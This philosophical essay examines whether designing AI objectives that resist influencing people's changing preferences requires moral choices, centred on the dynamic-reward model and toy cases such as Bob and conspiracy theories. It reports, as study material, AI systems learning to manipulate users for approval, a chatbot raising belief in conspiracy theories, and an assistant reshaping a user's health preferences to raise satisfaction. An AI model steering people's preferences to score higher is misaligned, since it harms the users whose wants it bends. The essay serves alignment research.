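# Whether AI objectives that resist influencing people require substantive moral choices

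## Preferences that an AI can change

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people want them to. The usual method treats a person's preferences as fixed. Developers collect evidence of those preferences, such as choices or ratings, turn it into a score, and train the system to raise the score. But preferences change, and a system that talks with someone every day or picks what they read helps change them. Such a system can score well by doing what the person wants or by getting the person to want what it does. Researchers have looked for objectives that rule out the second, at least where it does harm. Their work raises the philosophical question of whether designers can specify such an objective without judging which of a person's preferences should count.

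Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, start with an everyday case. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. Refusing would override what she wants now, but complying would disregard an instruction she gave for exactly this situation. In a second version, the assistant itself causes the change in what she wants. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating fast food without guilt and is sincerely content. The Alice who made the first request might find this horrifying.

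Preferences also change without AI. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence from psychology and economics that hunger alters patience and appetite for risk, that people value an option more after choosing it, and that the wording of a question can shift the answer. A designer therefore cannot simply aim to keep a person's preferences fixed. Alignment methods still mostly ignore this problem. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), developers assume fixed preferences when they adopt one set of values as a permanent target, and personalised assistants rely on the same assumption when they take the user's currently inferred preferences as their permanent target.

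### One reward function for each state of mind

The vocabulary for this problem comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introduction to the subject, defines a policy as the rule the system uses to decide what to do. "Order whatever Alice asks for" and "refuse fast food on weekdays" are both policies. A reward function gives a number to each action and its result. The horizon is the number of steps over which the designers count rewards, where a step is any unit in which the system acts once, such as one reply or one recommended video. The objective is the quantity the system maximises over the whole course of events, which in the simplest textbook case is the plain sum of rewards up to the horizon.

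That textbook case has a single, fixed reward function. This suits a video game, where the points for a move do not depend on anyone's mood. It suits people less well because their preferences change with experience. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models from people's judgements, notes this mismatch.

Carroll and colleagues keep the apparatus and drop the assumption. Their model, the dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), has five parts:

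- a set $S$ of states of the outside world;
- a set $\Theta$ of preference states;
- a set $A$ of actions open to the AI;
- a transition function $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$;
- a family of reward functions $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, one for each $\theta$.

A preference state θ (which the paper calls a "cognitive state") is everything in a person that affects how they evaluate outcomes at a given time, including beliefs and emotions. The transition function gives the joint probability of the next world state and the next preference state, given the current ones and the AI's action, so one action can change both. For example, a reassuring remark about cholesterol changes how Alice will rate her next food delivery, even though the remark itself delivers no food.

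Each reward function $R_\theta$ in the family can rate things that happen when the person is no longer in θ. For example, when Alice is health-minded, she has a view about the order she will place next month when she is hungrier, and she expressed that view when she asked for refusals.

Carroll and colleagues argue that the main difficulty would remain if, instead of treating θ separately, the model included the person's mind in the state of the world and used a single reward function that takes it as an input. Either the person as they are at each step rates that step, which is one contestable choice among several, or the rater still has to be chosen. They also prove that once the objective for a DR-MDP is fixed, an ordinary decision process with an unchanging reward and a memory of everything that has happened so far has the same best policies. In principle, then, the new difficulty is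 in choosing an objective rather than optimising it.

What belongs in θ is not sharply defined. Informally, Carroll and colleagues take $R_\theta$ to be whatever the best available technique for learning rewards would return for a person in that state, and such techniques do not cleanly separate lasting values from hunger, bias or mistaken belief. They grant that it would be odd to say that a person's reward function changed because breakfast is over, but they leave the model neutral on what counts as a real change of preference. Part of their reason is that a designer who models beliefs separately still has to choose whether the AI scores outcomes by the user's beliefs, which gives it a reason to deceive, or by correct beliefs, which the user may not share.

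### Influence, incentives and ambiguity

Influence only makes sense relative to something. Carroll and colleagues compare against the inaction policy, written $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, which is the policy of always doing nothing. Under it the person passes through some sequence of preference states $\theta_0, \theta_1, \dots, \theta_{H-1}$, where $H$ is the horizon. Chance may play a part, so the baseline is a probability distribution over such sequences. A policy $\pi$ influences the person if it produces a different distribution:

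$$P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \neq P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

What "doing nothing" amounts to for a real assistant is far from obvious, as they acknowledge.

An objective creates an influence incentive when every policy that is best by that objective influences the person. If even one of the best policies leaves the person's development as it would otherwise have been, there is no incentive in this sense. The definition does not require intention or harm. An objective that rewards only randomness in the AI's behaviour would create an influence incentive wherever random behaviour happens to unsettle the user, and an objective for a good tutor may create one too.

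The remaining definition concerns disagreement between a person's possible selves. A policy is best according to θ if it maximises the expected total when $R_\theta$ rates every step, whichever state the person is actually in at the time. A preference state is reachable if it has some chance of occurring under at least one policy. A situation is normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best according to every reachable state. If there is no ambiguity, the AI can follow a policy that all the selves rank first. A situation can be ambiguous even when the AI does not influence the person's preferences, as in the first version of Alice's case, where the assistant plays no part in her change of heart.

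### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The paper's central example reduces this to four numbers. The outside world has a single, unchanging state. Bob has two preference states, unconvinced and convinced, and starts out unconvinced. At each step the AI either shows him conspiracy theories, after which he is convinced, or does nothing, after which he is unconvinced. His ratings are as follows.

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
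|---|---|---|
| Unconvinced Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Convinced Bob | −100 | +100 |

Each row gives Bob's preferences for every step, including those at which he is in the other state. When he is unconvinced, he wants no such material, even if he later becomes a believer, and when he is convinced, he wants it at every step, even those at which he has lapsed.

Now suppose the horizon is three steps and the objective adds up Bob's ratings as they occur, so that he rates each action by the preferences he has at that step. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to it, since each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. If the AI does nothing throughout, it collects 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. If it shows conspiracy theories throughout, Bob rates the first step at −100, but that step convinces him and he rates the next two at +100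 each, for a total of −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Mixtures do worse than either. For instance, waiting one step and then starting yields 10 − 100 + 100 = 10.

With a horizon of two steps, influencing Bob yields less than leaving him alone, 0 against 20. From three steps on it yields more, and the gap grows by 90 with each further step, so at ten steps the totals are 800 and 100. The best policy is then always to show Bob the material. He would have stayed unconvinced under the inaction policy, so this policy influences him. Because no other policy does equally well, the objective creates an influence incentive.

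The verdict changes with the rater. These are the three-step totals when Bob rates as he goes along, and when one Bob rates everything:

| Policy over three steps | Ratings as they occur | Unconvinced Bob rates all | Convinced Bob rates all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always do nothing | 30 | 30 | −300 |
| Always show conspiracy theories | 100 | −300 | 300 |

The AI should leave Bob alone according to his initial preferences, but it should never stop according to his later ones. No policy is best under both sets of preferences, so the situation is normatively ambiguous.

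The influence incentive does not depend heavily on the exact figures. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for a simple class of cases with two preference states, no chance events, and a change that the person cannot undo. If the long-run average real-time reward per step can be higher after the change than the best average available without it, a long enough horizon always produces an influence incentive. Bob's case falls just outside this class because he recovers when the AI stops, but the same reasoning applies, since a reward of 100 per step eventually adds up to more than 10 per step, however much reward is lost at the start.

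A defender of real-time reward could argue that, if the numbers are right, the AI ought to convince Bob because 100 is more than 30. Carroll and colleagues answer that this argument assumes that a person's good is a sum over moments, that the ratings of different selves share one scale, and that the learned numbers are accurate enough to compare. The second assumption matters most here. All eight objectives they examine use sums over time, so adding cannot be the only problem, but this sum weighs one Bob's −100 against another Bob's +100 as though a single person had reported both.

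The −100 may also be too small. If unconvinced Bob dreads becoming a believer, his rating of that first exposure should reflect all the years he would spend as one. He would have to rate it below −170 for doing nothing to be the better policy over three steps, and below −800 over ten. Carroll and colleagues regard this as strategic voting. If unconvinced Bob can lower his rating to block the outcome, convinced Bob can raise his own to restore it, and so on without end. That reply works against tactical ratings but is weaker against sincere ones, since Bob might honestly regard the loss of his outlook as a very great harm. The model gives him no direct way to express this, because its reward functions can rate actions and states of the outside world but not the change from one preference state to another, a limitation that Carroll and colleagues acknowledge.

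Bob is a toy example, but people respond to AI systems in a somewhat similar way. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then had a chatbot argue for or against it. When the chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, argued in favour, average belief rose by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, and by nearly 14 in a version without safeguards. Participants who heard the case for the theory also rated the chatbot as more collaborative and its arguments as better than participants who heard the case against did. A second conversation that corrected the false claims lowered average belief to below its starting level. One newer model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote the theories.

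In those experiments the researchers told the chatbot to persuade, but a system might also learn to influence people merely because its objective rewards it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) gives evidence of this from simulations, in which language models trained on user feedback learned manipulative strategies for winning approval. Data from real use provide weaker evidence in the same direction. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for exchanges that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind, the potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential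 for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline rate. This may only mean that some people like to defer to an assistant, but an objective built from raw ratings can still favour such exchanges.

Most people who hear about Bob side with the unconvinced Bob. Some will say that he came first, others that the AI did not shape him, and others that he is right about the world. The four numbers include none of these reasons. Kanwal and Tran conclude from the model that alignment stays underdetermined until someone assumes which of a person's evolving preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues test eight objectives, including real-time reward, on cases like this one. All eight raise the question of whether anyone can write an objective that handles such cases without deciding which Bob is right.

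## Technical, procedural and substantive choices

Carroll and colleagues write that choosing an objective in a normatively ambiguous situation "entails a normative choice", because designers must specify which reward function the AI should serve when a person's possible selves disagree. This could mean only that designers bring values to their work, as bridge builders do when they decide how much risk of collapse to accept. It could also mean that designers must judge whether convinced or unconvinced Bob has the better claim to be served. Evidence for one reading may not support the other.

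### A test and three parameters

As a working test, a choice is technical if people who agree on the facts and on a stated aim must settle it the same way, and moral if they could still settle it differently because their values differ.

The learning rate, for example, sets how far a system's internal parameters move at each step of training. If it is too high, training becomes unstable, and if it is too low, training takes needlessly long. Two engineers who both want the lowest average error within a fixed budget can try several rates and keep the one that does best. If they still disagree, more experiments will settle the disagreement, whatever the engineers' politics or religion.

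The learning rate and the length of training together determine how far a model gets, and choosing them is a technical matter only once engineers have decided whose errors count. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) shows that standard training tends to learn the features of a majority group first and those of a minority much later. In one image-classification experiment, about 3% of the examples came from the minority. A model trained first on the majority alone needed an average of 469 further passes through all the data to approach the solution that takes account of both groups, although the parameters of the majority-only and two-group solutions differed by only about 0.6%. An engineer who cares about average error might stop early, while one who wants good results for every group would continue.

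A tolerance for false alarms is different, because the obvious statement of the aim leaves it open. Suppose that developers build a monitor to block manipulative messages from an assistant and let the rest through. For each message, the monitor estimates a probability $p$ that it is manipulative. Let $c_a$ be the cost of blocking a harmless message and $c_m$ the cost of letting a manipulative one through. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

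$$p > \frac{c_a}{c_a + c_m}$$

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should block any message with more than a 10% chance of being manipulative. If a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, perhaps because the user hates interference, the threshold should be 90%. The developers can agree on every error rate and still disagree about how bad each kind of error is. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) similarly argues that the right threshold for decisions on criminal defendants depends on how the decision-maker values true and false positives and negatives.

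The remaining parameter is the preference state that the AI should serve. In Bob's case, everyone can agree on all four ratings, on what each action does to him and on the aim of serving his preferences, and still disagree about what the AI should do. Carroll and colleagues point out that this difficulty remains throughout their analysis even though they assume that the designer already knows the person's reward functions and how these change, so better measurement would not remove it. Someone who thinks that what is good for a person is a matter of fact could reply that the parties must be missing a fact, but the model does not include that fact.

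The tolerance and the preference state are both moral choices, but a designer can leave the tolerance to the user, for example through a setting for "warn me more often". Leaving the choice of preference state to the user is harder, because unconvinced Bob and convinced Bob will give different answers, and the designer has to decide which of them to ask.

A weakness of the test is that anyone can make a moral choice look technical by writing the answer into the aim. For example, if the stated aim is to serve Bob as he was at the start, only calculation remains. Using the test fairly therefore means starting with an aim that both sides accept and identifying what someone had to add to it to get a definite answer.

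### Three theses about values

The claim that an objective requires a normative choice can then mean at least three things:

- The weak thesis is that some value judgement enters into the design of an objective, as it does in any engineering.
- The middle thesis is that someone must choose a procedural standard, which is a rule about how a preference came about that does not mention what the preference is for.
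- The strong thesis is that someone must make a substantive moral choice, by judging that some preferences, or some ways of changing them, are better or more legitimate than others.

The weak thesis can be true even when the strong one is false. Take, for example, a device that reminds Carla to take her blood-pressure tablets. In every preference state she could reach, she wants a reminder when she has missed a dose and not otherwise, so her case has no normative ambiguity. The device's engineers still have to decide how much to test it before selling it. More testing means fewer faulty devices, but patients go without one for months longer. Engineers with the same data could weigh those harms differently, so the decision requires a value judgement. But it does not require them to judge which of Carla's preference states is right or which influences on her are legitimate.

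To illustrate the middle thesis, suppose that Bob and his family agree that his assistant will follow whatever preferences he registered on 1 January, because a dated record is easy to check. The assistant will follow unconvinced Bob's preferences if he registered them before his conversion, and convinced Bob's if he registered them afterwards. People who adopt this rule only because it is easy to check have not ranked the two outlooks. A critic will ask why an old record should bind the present Bob. If all good answers rely on some influences being more legitimate than others, the middle thesis becomes the strong one. We can only find out whether they all do by looking at particular standards.

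Carroll and colleagues leave open whether the strong thesis holds in every case. They conclude that designers face a trade-off. Designers can add value only where it is unambiguous, which risks favouring inaction, or they can make difficult calls about which kinds of influence are acceptable. The second option requires the judgement that the strong thesis describes. The first would be less useful but might avoid that judgement, if designers can define "unambiguous" and "inaction" without making it.

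### The argument from inductive risk

The best-known general argument that technical work contains value judgements comes from the philosophy of science. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argues that scientists make ethical judgements when they assess evidence. Part of their job is to accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so accepting one means deciding that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical matter. The argument does not rely on the familiar points that scientists choose their topics and have human biases. Defenders of value-free science can reply to those points that choosing a topic comes before the science begins and that good scientists try to minimise their biases.

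Rudner compares the quality-control hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. We demand much more evidence about the drug because a mistake could kill someone. The choice of significance level in statistics also depends on how serious a mistake would be. A test at the 5% level will find an effect about one time in twenty when there is none, and no theorem establishes that this is the right rate. Rudner also wonders how improbable the Manhattan Project scientists required an uncontrollable chain reaction to be before they set off the first atomic bomb.

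One objection is that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave others to act on the number. Rudner answers that reporting a probability of $p$ means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is $p$, so the same problem returns. This answer is too quick, because a chemist can estimate the chance that a drug is safe without first deciding how bad a poisoning would be, even if the seriousness of the matter affects how carefully she checks. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but defends the conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, arguing that they must, for practical reasons, make value judgements in giving advice.

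The objection has even less force against the developers of an AI system, who must not only report probabilities but also decide whether to release the system. Either decision treats some hypothesis about its safety as good enough to act on. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes that safety claims should require stronger evidence as the possible failure becomes more severe and harder to reverse. He borrows the idea from fields such as aviation, where designers aim for a probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour, but he does not think alignment researchers have the data to set such a figure.

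Researchers also make decisions of this kind before release, when they interpret test scores. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) considers a contest in which machine-learning models predicted people's life outcomes poorly. If researchers wrongly conclude that such outcomes are hard to predict, governments may miss the chance to make policy more effective. If they wrongly conclude the opposite, governments may waste money on algorithms that fail the people they are supposed to help.

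Inductive risk supports the weak thesis well but does little to support the strong one. Two developers could agree that the AI should serve unconvinced Bob but disagree about how much testing it needs before release, or agree about the testing but disagree about Bob. The argument shows that people must weigh the harms of error, but it doesn't settle whether they must also rank a person's preferences before they can say what an error is.

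### Values inside alignment research

In *Values in science and AI alignment research*, Dung argues that values enter more deeply into empirical alignment research than into most sciences. Following other philosophers, he distinguishes ethical alignment, which is about choosing the right goals, from technical alignment, which is about getting a system to pursue the goals its designers intend. Ethical alignment unsurprisingly involves values, but Dung claims that technical alignment does too.

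Part of his case is inductive risk. The field is young, its methods are uncertain, and its verdicts can affect which systems companies release and how governments regulate them. The other part relies on what the philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls mixed claims. A mixed claim, such as "This training method makes chatbots more helpful", states a causal or statistical relation, but at least one of its terms presupposes a value judgement. Suppose users give low ratings to long, careful answers because these take effort to read. Someone who thinks such answers are more helpful will conclude that training on user ratings works less well than its developers believe. That person and the developers could agree on all the data and still disagree about whether the method works.

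This comes closer to the strong thesis than inductive risk does, because calling an answer helpful can involve a view about what is good for the user. The best objection is that researchers can make their claims conditional. Dung discusses versions of this objection from the philosophers Gregor Betz and Uwe Peters. For example, researchers can say that a method makes a chatbot more helpful if helpfulness is whatever these raters prefer, rather than simply that it makes the chatbot more helpful. People with quite different values can accept the conditional claim and argue separately about whether helpfulness is what the raters prefer.

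Dung replies mainly that researchers do not work this way. In the abstracts of the empirical studies he cites as examples, he finds that the researchers do not identify any of their assumptions as ethical or normative. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey, provides similar evidence. It examined 94 frequently cited papers on aligning AI with values, published up to 2024, and found that 79% neither defined nor described values and 91% did not specify whose values they meant. The 79% figure is approximate because the annotators agreed only about three-quarters of the time on whether a paper defined values. The survey also contains a counterexample, which shows that careful reporting is possible. The researchers who trained GPT-3 on human ratings wrote that they had aligned it with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their own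 labellers and researchers, rather than with human values in general.

Dung's reply therefore concerns researchers' habits, which can change. For the design of an objective, a better reply is that an assistant cannot act on a conditional. Everyone can accept that Bob's initial preferences favour one policy and his later preferences favour the opposite. But the application has to follow one of them when Bob opens it, so whoever deploys it has chosen which preferences count, perhaps without noticing. Conditional reporting moves this choice from the researcher to the deployer and makes it easier to see, but it leaves open whether the deployer can choose by a procedural standard or has to make a substantive moral choice.

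### Whether values can wait

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) doubts the "simple thesis" that researchers can solve the technical problem of encoding values in a way that lets anyone load whatever values they like later. Gabriel's reason is that the methods used to build AI may affect which values it can hold, so engineers may not be able to finish their work before whoever deploys the system makes the moral choice.

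Gabriel's main example is reinforcement learning. Because it maximises total reward, it resembles act utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the greatest total happiness. It fits less easily with rights, which are supposed to hold even when violating them would increase the total. For example, a designer might believe that nobody may try to influence Bob's beliefs without his consent, however much he would gain. A fixed penalty would misrepresent this right, because enough later reward would outweigh the penalty. The designer could impose a strict constraint instead, but Gabriel notes that the most promising methods for doing so require designers to specify the constraint fully in advance and tend to satisfy it only approximately.

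The choice of values also affects the choice of methods. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) points out that possible targets of alignment, such as a person's instructions or their well-being, differ in the cost and reliability of the relevant data, which affects what technical approach is feasible. For example, it is much easier to record what Alice orders than to find out what is good for her.

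One objection to Gabriel is that he has identified a limitation of particular methods, and methods change. Dung describes a later technique, constitutional AI, in which a language model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles. Such a list can mention rights as easily as happiness. Training still maximises a score, so the model may not follow the principles reliably, but the simple thesis looks more plausible than it did when developers had to express every value as a number. Gabriel's position allows for this, because he claims only that the methods may influence which values designers can encode, and he treats openness to many values as a worthwhile goal that developers would have to pursue deliberately. He can still say that some values may be harder to encode, or may be followed less reliably. That gives designers a reason to think about values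 early, but it does not show that they must choose between Bob's two outlooks.

Gabriel makes another argument that does not depend on the training method. Some researchers hope to avoid specifying moral principles by having an AI infer values from people's behaviour. Gabriel replies that they would still have to decide whose behaviour to include, and whether to exclude people who are clearly unethical. If preferences change, they also have to decide when to collect the data. Data from before and after Bob's conversion would favour opposite policies, and combining them requires a rule for weighting each set.

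## What the comparison of eight objectives established

A rule for weighting Bob's earlier and later preferences amounts to an objective. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, most of which resemble something researchers already use or have proposed. For each of five small examples, they work out the best policy under each objective and label it acceptable, unacceptable or hard to assess.

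### The five examples

One example is Bob and the conspiracy theories. The other four are also toy cases:

- Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though poetry would not make him happy. He is not pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike it.
- A reader can get ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait pleases the reader for a moment, then leaves them disillusioned and less satisfied in the long run. Carroll and colleagues count ordinary news as "doing nothing", a choice they call somewhat arbitrary.
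- Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she does not want. Once energised, she wants nudges, even at times when she is tired. The ratings are the same as Bob's.
- Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. The AI can make him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three or four. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for.

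### Whose ratings count

Four of the objectives add up ratings over all the steps and differ only in the preference state that supplies them:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_?}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Real-time reward uses $\theta_t$, the person as they are at each step, and fails in Bob's case.

The final reward objective evaluates outcomes as the person would at the end ($\theta_H$), on the theory that people judge best in hindsight. The AI can therefore gain by changing how the person judges. Even with a horizon of one step, it gets a reward of 100 for convincing Bob, compared with 10 for leaving him alone.

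The initial reward objective evaluates outcomes using $\theta_0$, the person as they were at the start, so the AI gains nothing by changing the rater. But if Bob is already a believer when the assistant arrives, the best policy is to keep him a believer and to convert him back if he has doubts. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

Privileged reward uses a state $\theta^*$ that the designer regards as correct, such as what the person would want if they knew more and thought faster. Someone has to choose $\theta^*$ openly, and serving $\theta^*$ can still lead the person away from it.

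The other four objectives change more than the rater. Natural-shifts reward rates each step by the preferences the person would probably have had at that point if the AI had done nothing. It lets people change their minds by themselves, but it rules out helping them develop better than they would have alone, and it can still give the AI a reason to influence them. Myopic reward counts only the next step, so the AI gains nothing from changing preferences to get more reward later. It fails on clickbait, which brings reward immediately.

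Constrained real-time reward maximises real-time reward, but only among policies that leave the person's preferences to develop exactly as they would under inaction. This excludes influence by definition, but it also excludes most useful actions. ParetoUD (Pareto-unambiguous desirability) admits a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction according to every preference state the person could reach. It then discards any policy if another admissible policy is better according to at least one of those states and no worse according to the others. When the reachable preference states conflict sharply, inaction may be the only admissible policy.

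These objectives correspond only loosely to existing methods. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training language models on people's comparisons of answers, resembles different objectives depending on what counts as a step. If a step is a single fragment of text, the method resembles final reward, because people judge an answer after it could have persuaded them. If a step is a whole reply, it resembles myopic reward.

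### The would-be poet

An AI can have a reason to change what a person wants even under initial reward, which looks like the safest of the simple options because it ignores everything the person comes to want later. Carroll and colleagues show this with Derek's case, which they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit.

While Derek is ambitious, he rates every step of a life of poetry highly. An assistant that maximises his initial ratings will therefore encourage him to start writing and to keep at it. Once he starts, he comes to dislike it and rates each further step at −10. The objective doesn't include these later ratings, so the best policy would be the same however low they were. If the assistant had done nothing, Derek would have stayed ambitious, so the objective creates an influence incentive. The AI gains nothing from the change of preference itself, which is a side effect of the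 outcome Derek first wanted.

Charlie's case is similar. He rates drinking one unit of water at −1 because he wants to drink two. Since he always drinks one unit less than he aims for, the assistant can get him to drink two only by making him aim for three. The original Charlie rates this result at 0, but the new Charlie, who is anxious and still missing his target, rates it at −5.

It follows from the definitions that initial reward can change the preferences it serves, but whether the assistant should have encouraged Derek depends on one's values. Derek wanted to be a poet even if it made him less happy. Carroll and colleagues label the assistant's policy unacceptable, but someone who thinks achievement can matter more than contentment might say the assistant did what a good friend would do.

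### The labels

The table gives their labels when each person starts in the state described above, with Bob unconvinced. Italics mark cases where the best policy is to do nothing throughout.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | News reader | Diana | Charlie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Unacceptable | *Acceptable* | Acceptable | Unclear | *Roughly acceptable* |
| Final reward | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | *Acceptable* | Unclear | *Roughly acceptable* |
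| Initial reward | *Acceptable* | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | *Roughly acceptable* | Unclear |
| Natural-shifts reward | *Acceptable* | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | *Roughly acceptable* | Unclear |
| Constrained real-time reward | *Acceptable* | *Acceptable* | *Acceptable* | *Roughly acceptable* | *Roughly acceptable* |
| Myopic reward | *Acceptable* | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | *Roughly acceptable* | Unacceptable |
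| Privileged reward | Depends on $\theta^*$ | Depends on $\theta^*$ | Depends on $\theta^*$ | Depends on $\theta^*$ | Unclear |
| ParetoUD | *Acceptable* | *Acceptable* | *Acceptable* | *Roughly acceptable* | Unclear |

Carroll and colleagues describe their labels as rough value judgements that readers may object to. Where several policies tie for best, they show the one that looks worst, which makes the objectives look somewhat less safe than they might be.

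Every favourable label in the table belongs to a policy of doing nothing, except the one for real-time reward in the news reader's case, where the AI serves ordinary news until the last step and then clickbait. None of the five examples contains an intervention that Carroll and colleagues clearly approve of. An AI that never did anything would therefore pass every test, as the constrained objective does, since its best policy is inaction in all five cases. The table contains good evidence that some objectives lead to bad influence, but it could not have shown that any objective is too cautious.

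### Eight counterexamples and an either/or

If one accepts the labels and the charge of excessive caution, the comparison shows that none of the eight proposals works as a general-purpose objective. The examples prove that failures can occur, which is all Carroll and colleagues claim. The examples do not show how often failures would occur with real people.

Nor does the comparison prove that every possible objective fails. Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting is a result of that stronger kind. It lists a few conditions and proves that no method of ranking three or more candidates meets them all. The comparison of eight objectives has no such list and no such proof, and in their abstract Carroll and colleagues say only that a straightforward solution may not exist. (They make a more general argument from the fact that Bob's case and Diana's have the same mathematics.)

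It is easy to write down a ninth objective. For example, the AI could score each policy by the lower of the totals that the two Bobs give it, and choose the policy with the highest score. Over three steps, doing nothing leaves convinced Bob at −300, and showing the material throughout leaves unconvinced Bob at −300. Showing it once gives them −80 and −100 respectively. Among fixed schedules, an AI with this objective would therefore expose Bob to conspiracy theories exactly once. Few people would want to build that assistant, but the comparison does not rule it out. Carroll and colleagues suggest that future work could borrow from the theory of voting and fair division to choose among policies that every self prefers to inaction.

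All eight objectives also use ratings of what a person wants. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question whether preferences adequately represent human values. An objective based on social norms, for instance, would fall outside the comparison, but its designers would have to decide which norms to include.

The overall conclusion is that each of the eight objectives either risks bad influence or is too cautious. Six recommend an unacceptable policy in at least one case, including privileged reward, which does so for some choices of $\theta^*$. The constrained objective and ParetoUD never do, so anyone willing to tolerate their caution can accept the whole comparison and still have an objective to use.

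### Whether "too cautious" is a value judgement

How much the constrained objective gives up depends on the setting. Influence may be the main point of a tutor or a therapy chatbot, as Carroll and colleagues note, so an objective that forbids it would make these products useless. The constraint is also very strict, because it requires the probabilities of different preference states to be exactly what they would be if the system did nothing. Even telling Alice that her usual restaurant has changed its recipes could count as influence, because she may then rate her next order differently.

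Calling the constraint excessive is a value judgement, since two people could agree on everything it prevents and still disagree about whether the protection is worth the loss. But it need not be a judgement about which preferences are better. Carla, from the earlier example, wants a reminder whenever she has missed a tablet, whatever preference state she is in. If reminders also make her less anxious about her health, they change her preference state, so the constrained objective withholds them. That leaves her worse off by the standards of every preference state she could be in, and a critic can call it too cautious without ranking those states. ParetoUD would allow the reminders.

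Diana's case is harder because tired Diana gets what she wants if the trainer leaves her on the couch. This is a loss only from the point of view of an energised Diana, who never comes to exist. Calling inaction too cautious here means siding with energised Diana, which is a substantive moral choice. A designer could decline to make that choice and accept every loss of this kind, but would still need to define inaction.

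### Rewriting the problem with one reward

Carroll and colleagues prove that, once someone has chosen an objective, an ordinary fixed-reward problem can replace a DR-MDP. A sceptic might therefore suspect that the whole difficulty comes from the notation. In the replacement problem, each state records everything that has happened so far, including every past action and preference state. The reward is zero at every step except the last, where it equals the objective's score for the recorded history. A policy is best in the replacement problem exactly when it is best by the original objective.

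Bob's three-step case has eight possible histories, one for each sequence of actions. A designer who favours real-time reward assigns a reward of 100 at the end of the history in which the AI always shows conspiracy theories, and 30 at the end of the one in which it does nothing. A designer who favours initial reward assigns −300 and 30 to the same two histories. Both now have an ordinary problem with a fixed reward, but they still disagree about Bob because the theorem gives no reason to prefer either choice of rewards.

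*Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) points out that DR-MDPs resemble reward machines, which make rewards depend on the order of past events. Its example is a machine that gives a reward only when someone eats dessert after the main course. The designer of that machine must first decide that dessert should come second.

The theorem covers only objectives that score each complete course of events. Its proof does not directly apply to the constrained objective or ParetoUD, which place conditions on a policy as a whole, including on the probabilities of outcomes that may not occur.

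Making θ part of the state of the world does not settle the matter either. The reward for one step then has the form

$$R(s_t, \theta_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1})$$

A single step involves two preference states, one from before the action and one from after it, and they may disagree. When the AI first shows Bob the material, he rates that step at −100 by his earlier preferences and at +100 by his later ones. Using only the earlier state, $\theta_t$, gives real-time reward again, and any other rule also requires choosing which preferences to rate the step by.

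The rewriting can also lose information. Unconvinced Bob has an opinion about the steps at which he would be a believer, but a function that includes only his rating of each step at the time omits that opinion. However, the combined reward can include a bonus or penalty for the change from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$, which the reward functions of a DR-MDP cannot do directly. A designer could deduct 1,000 points for converting Bob. But unconvinced Bob would presumably want a large deduction and convinced Bob a bonus, so the designer needs to know whose preference should determine the amount.

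### Comparing the ratings of different selves

The table labels real-time reward unacceptable only in Bob's case. Its defenders can therefore defend it against the table's result by insisting that convincing Bob is right if the numbers are right. The objection that the two Bobs' ratings may not be on the same scale applies even if neither Bob inflates his numbers.

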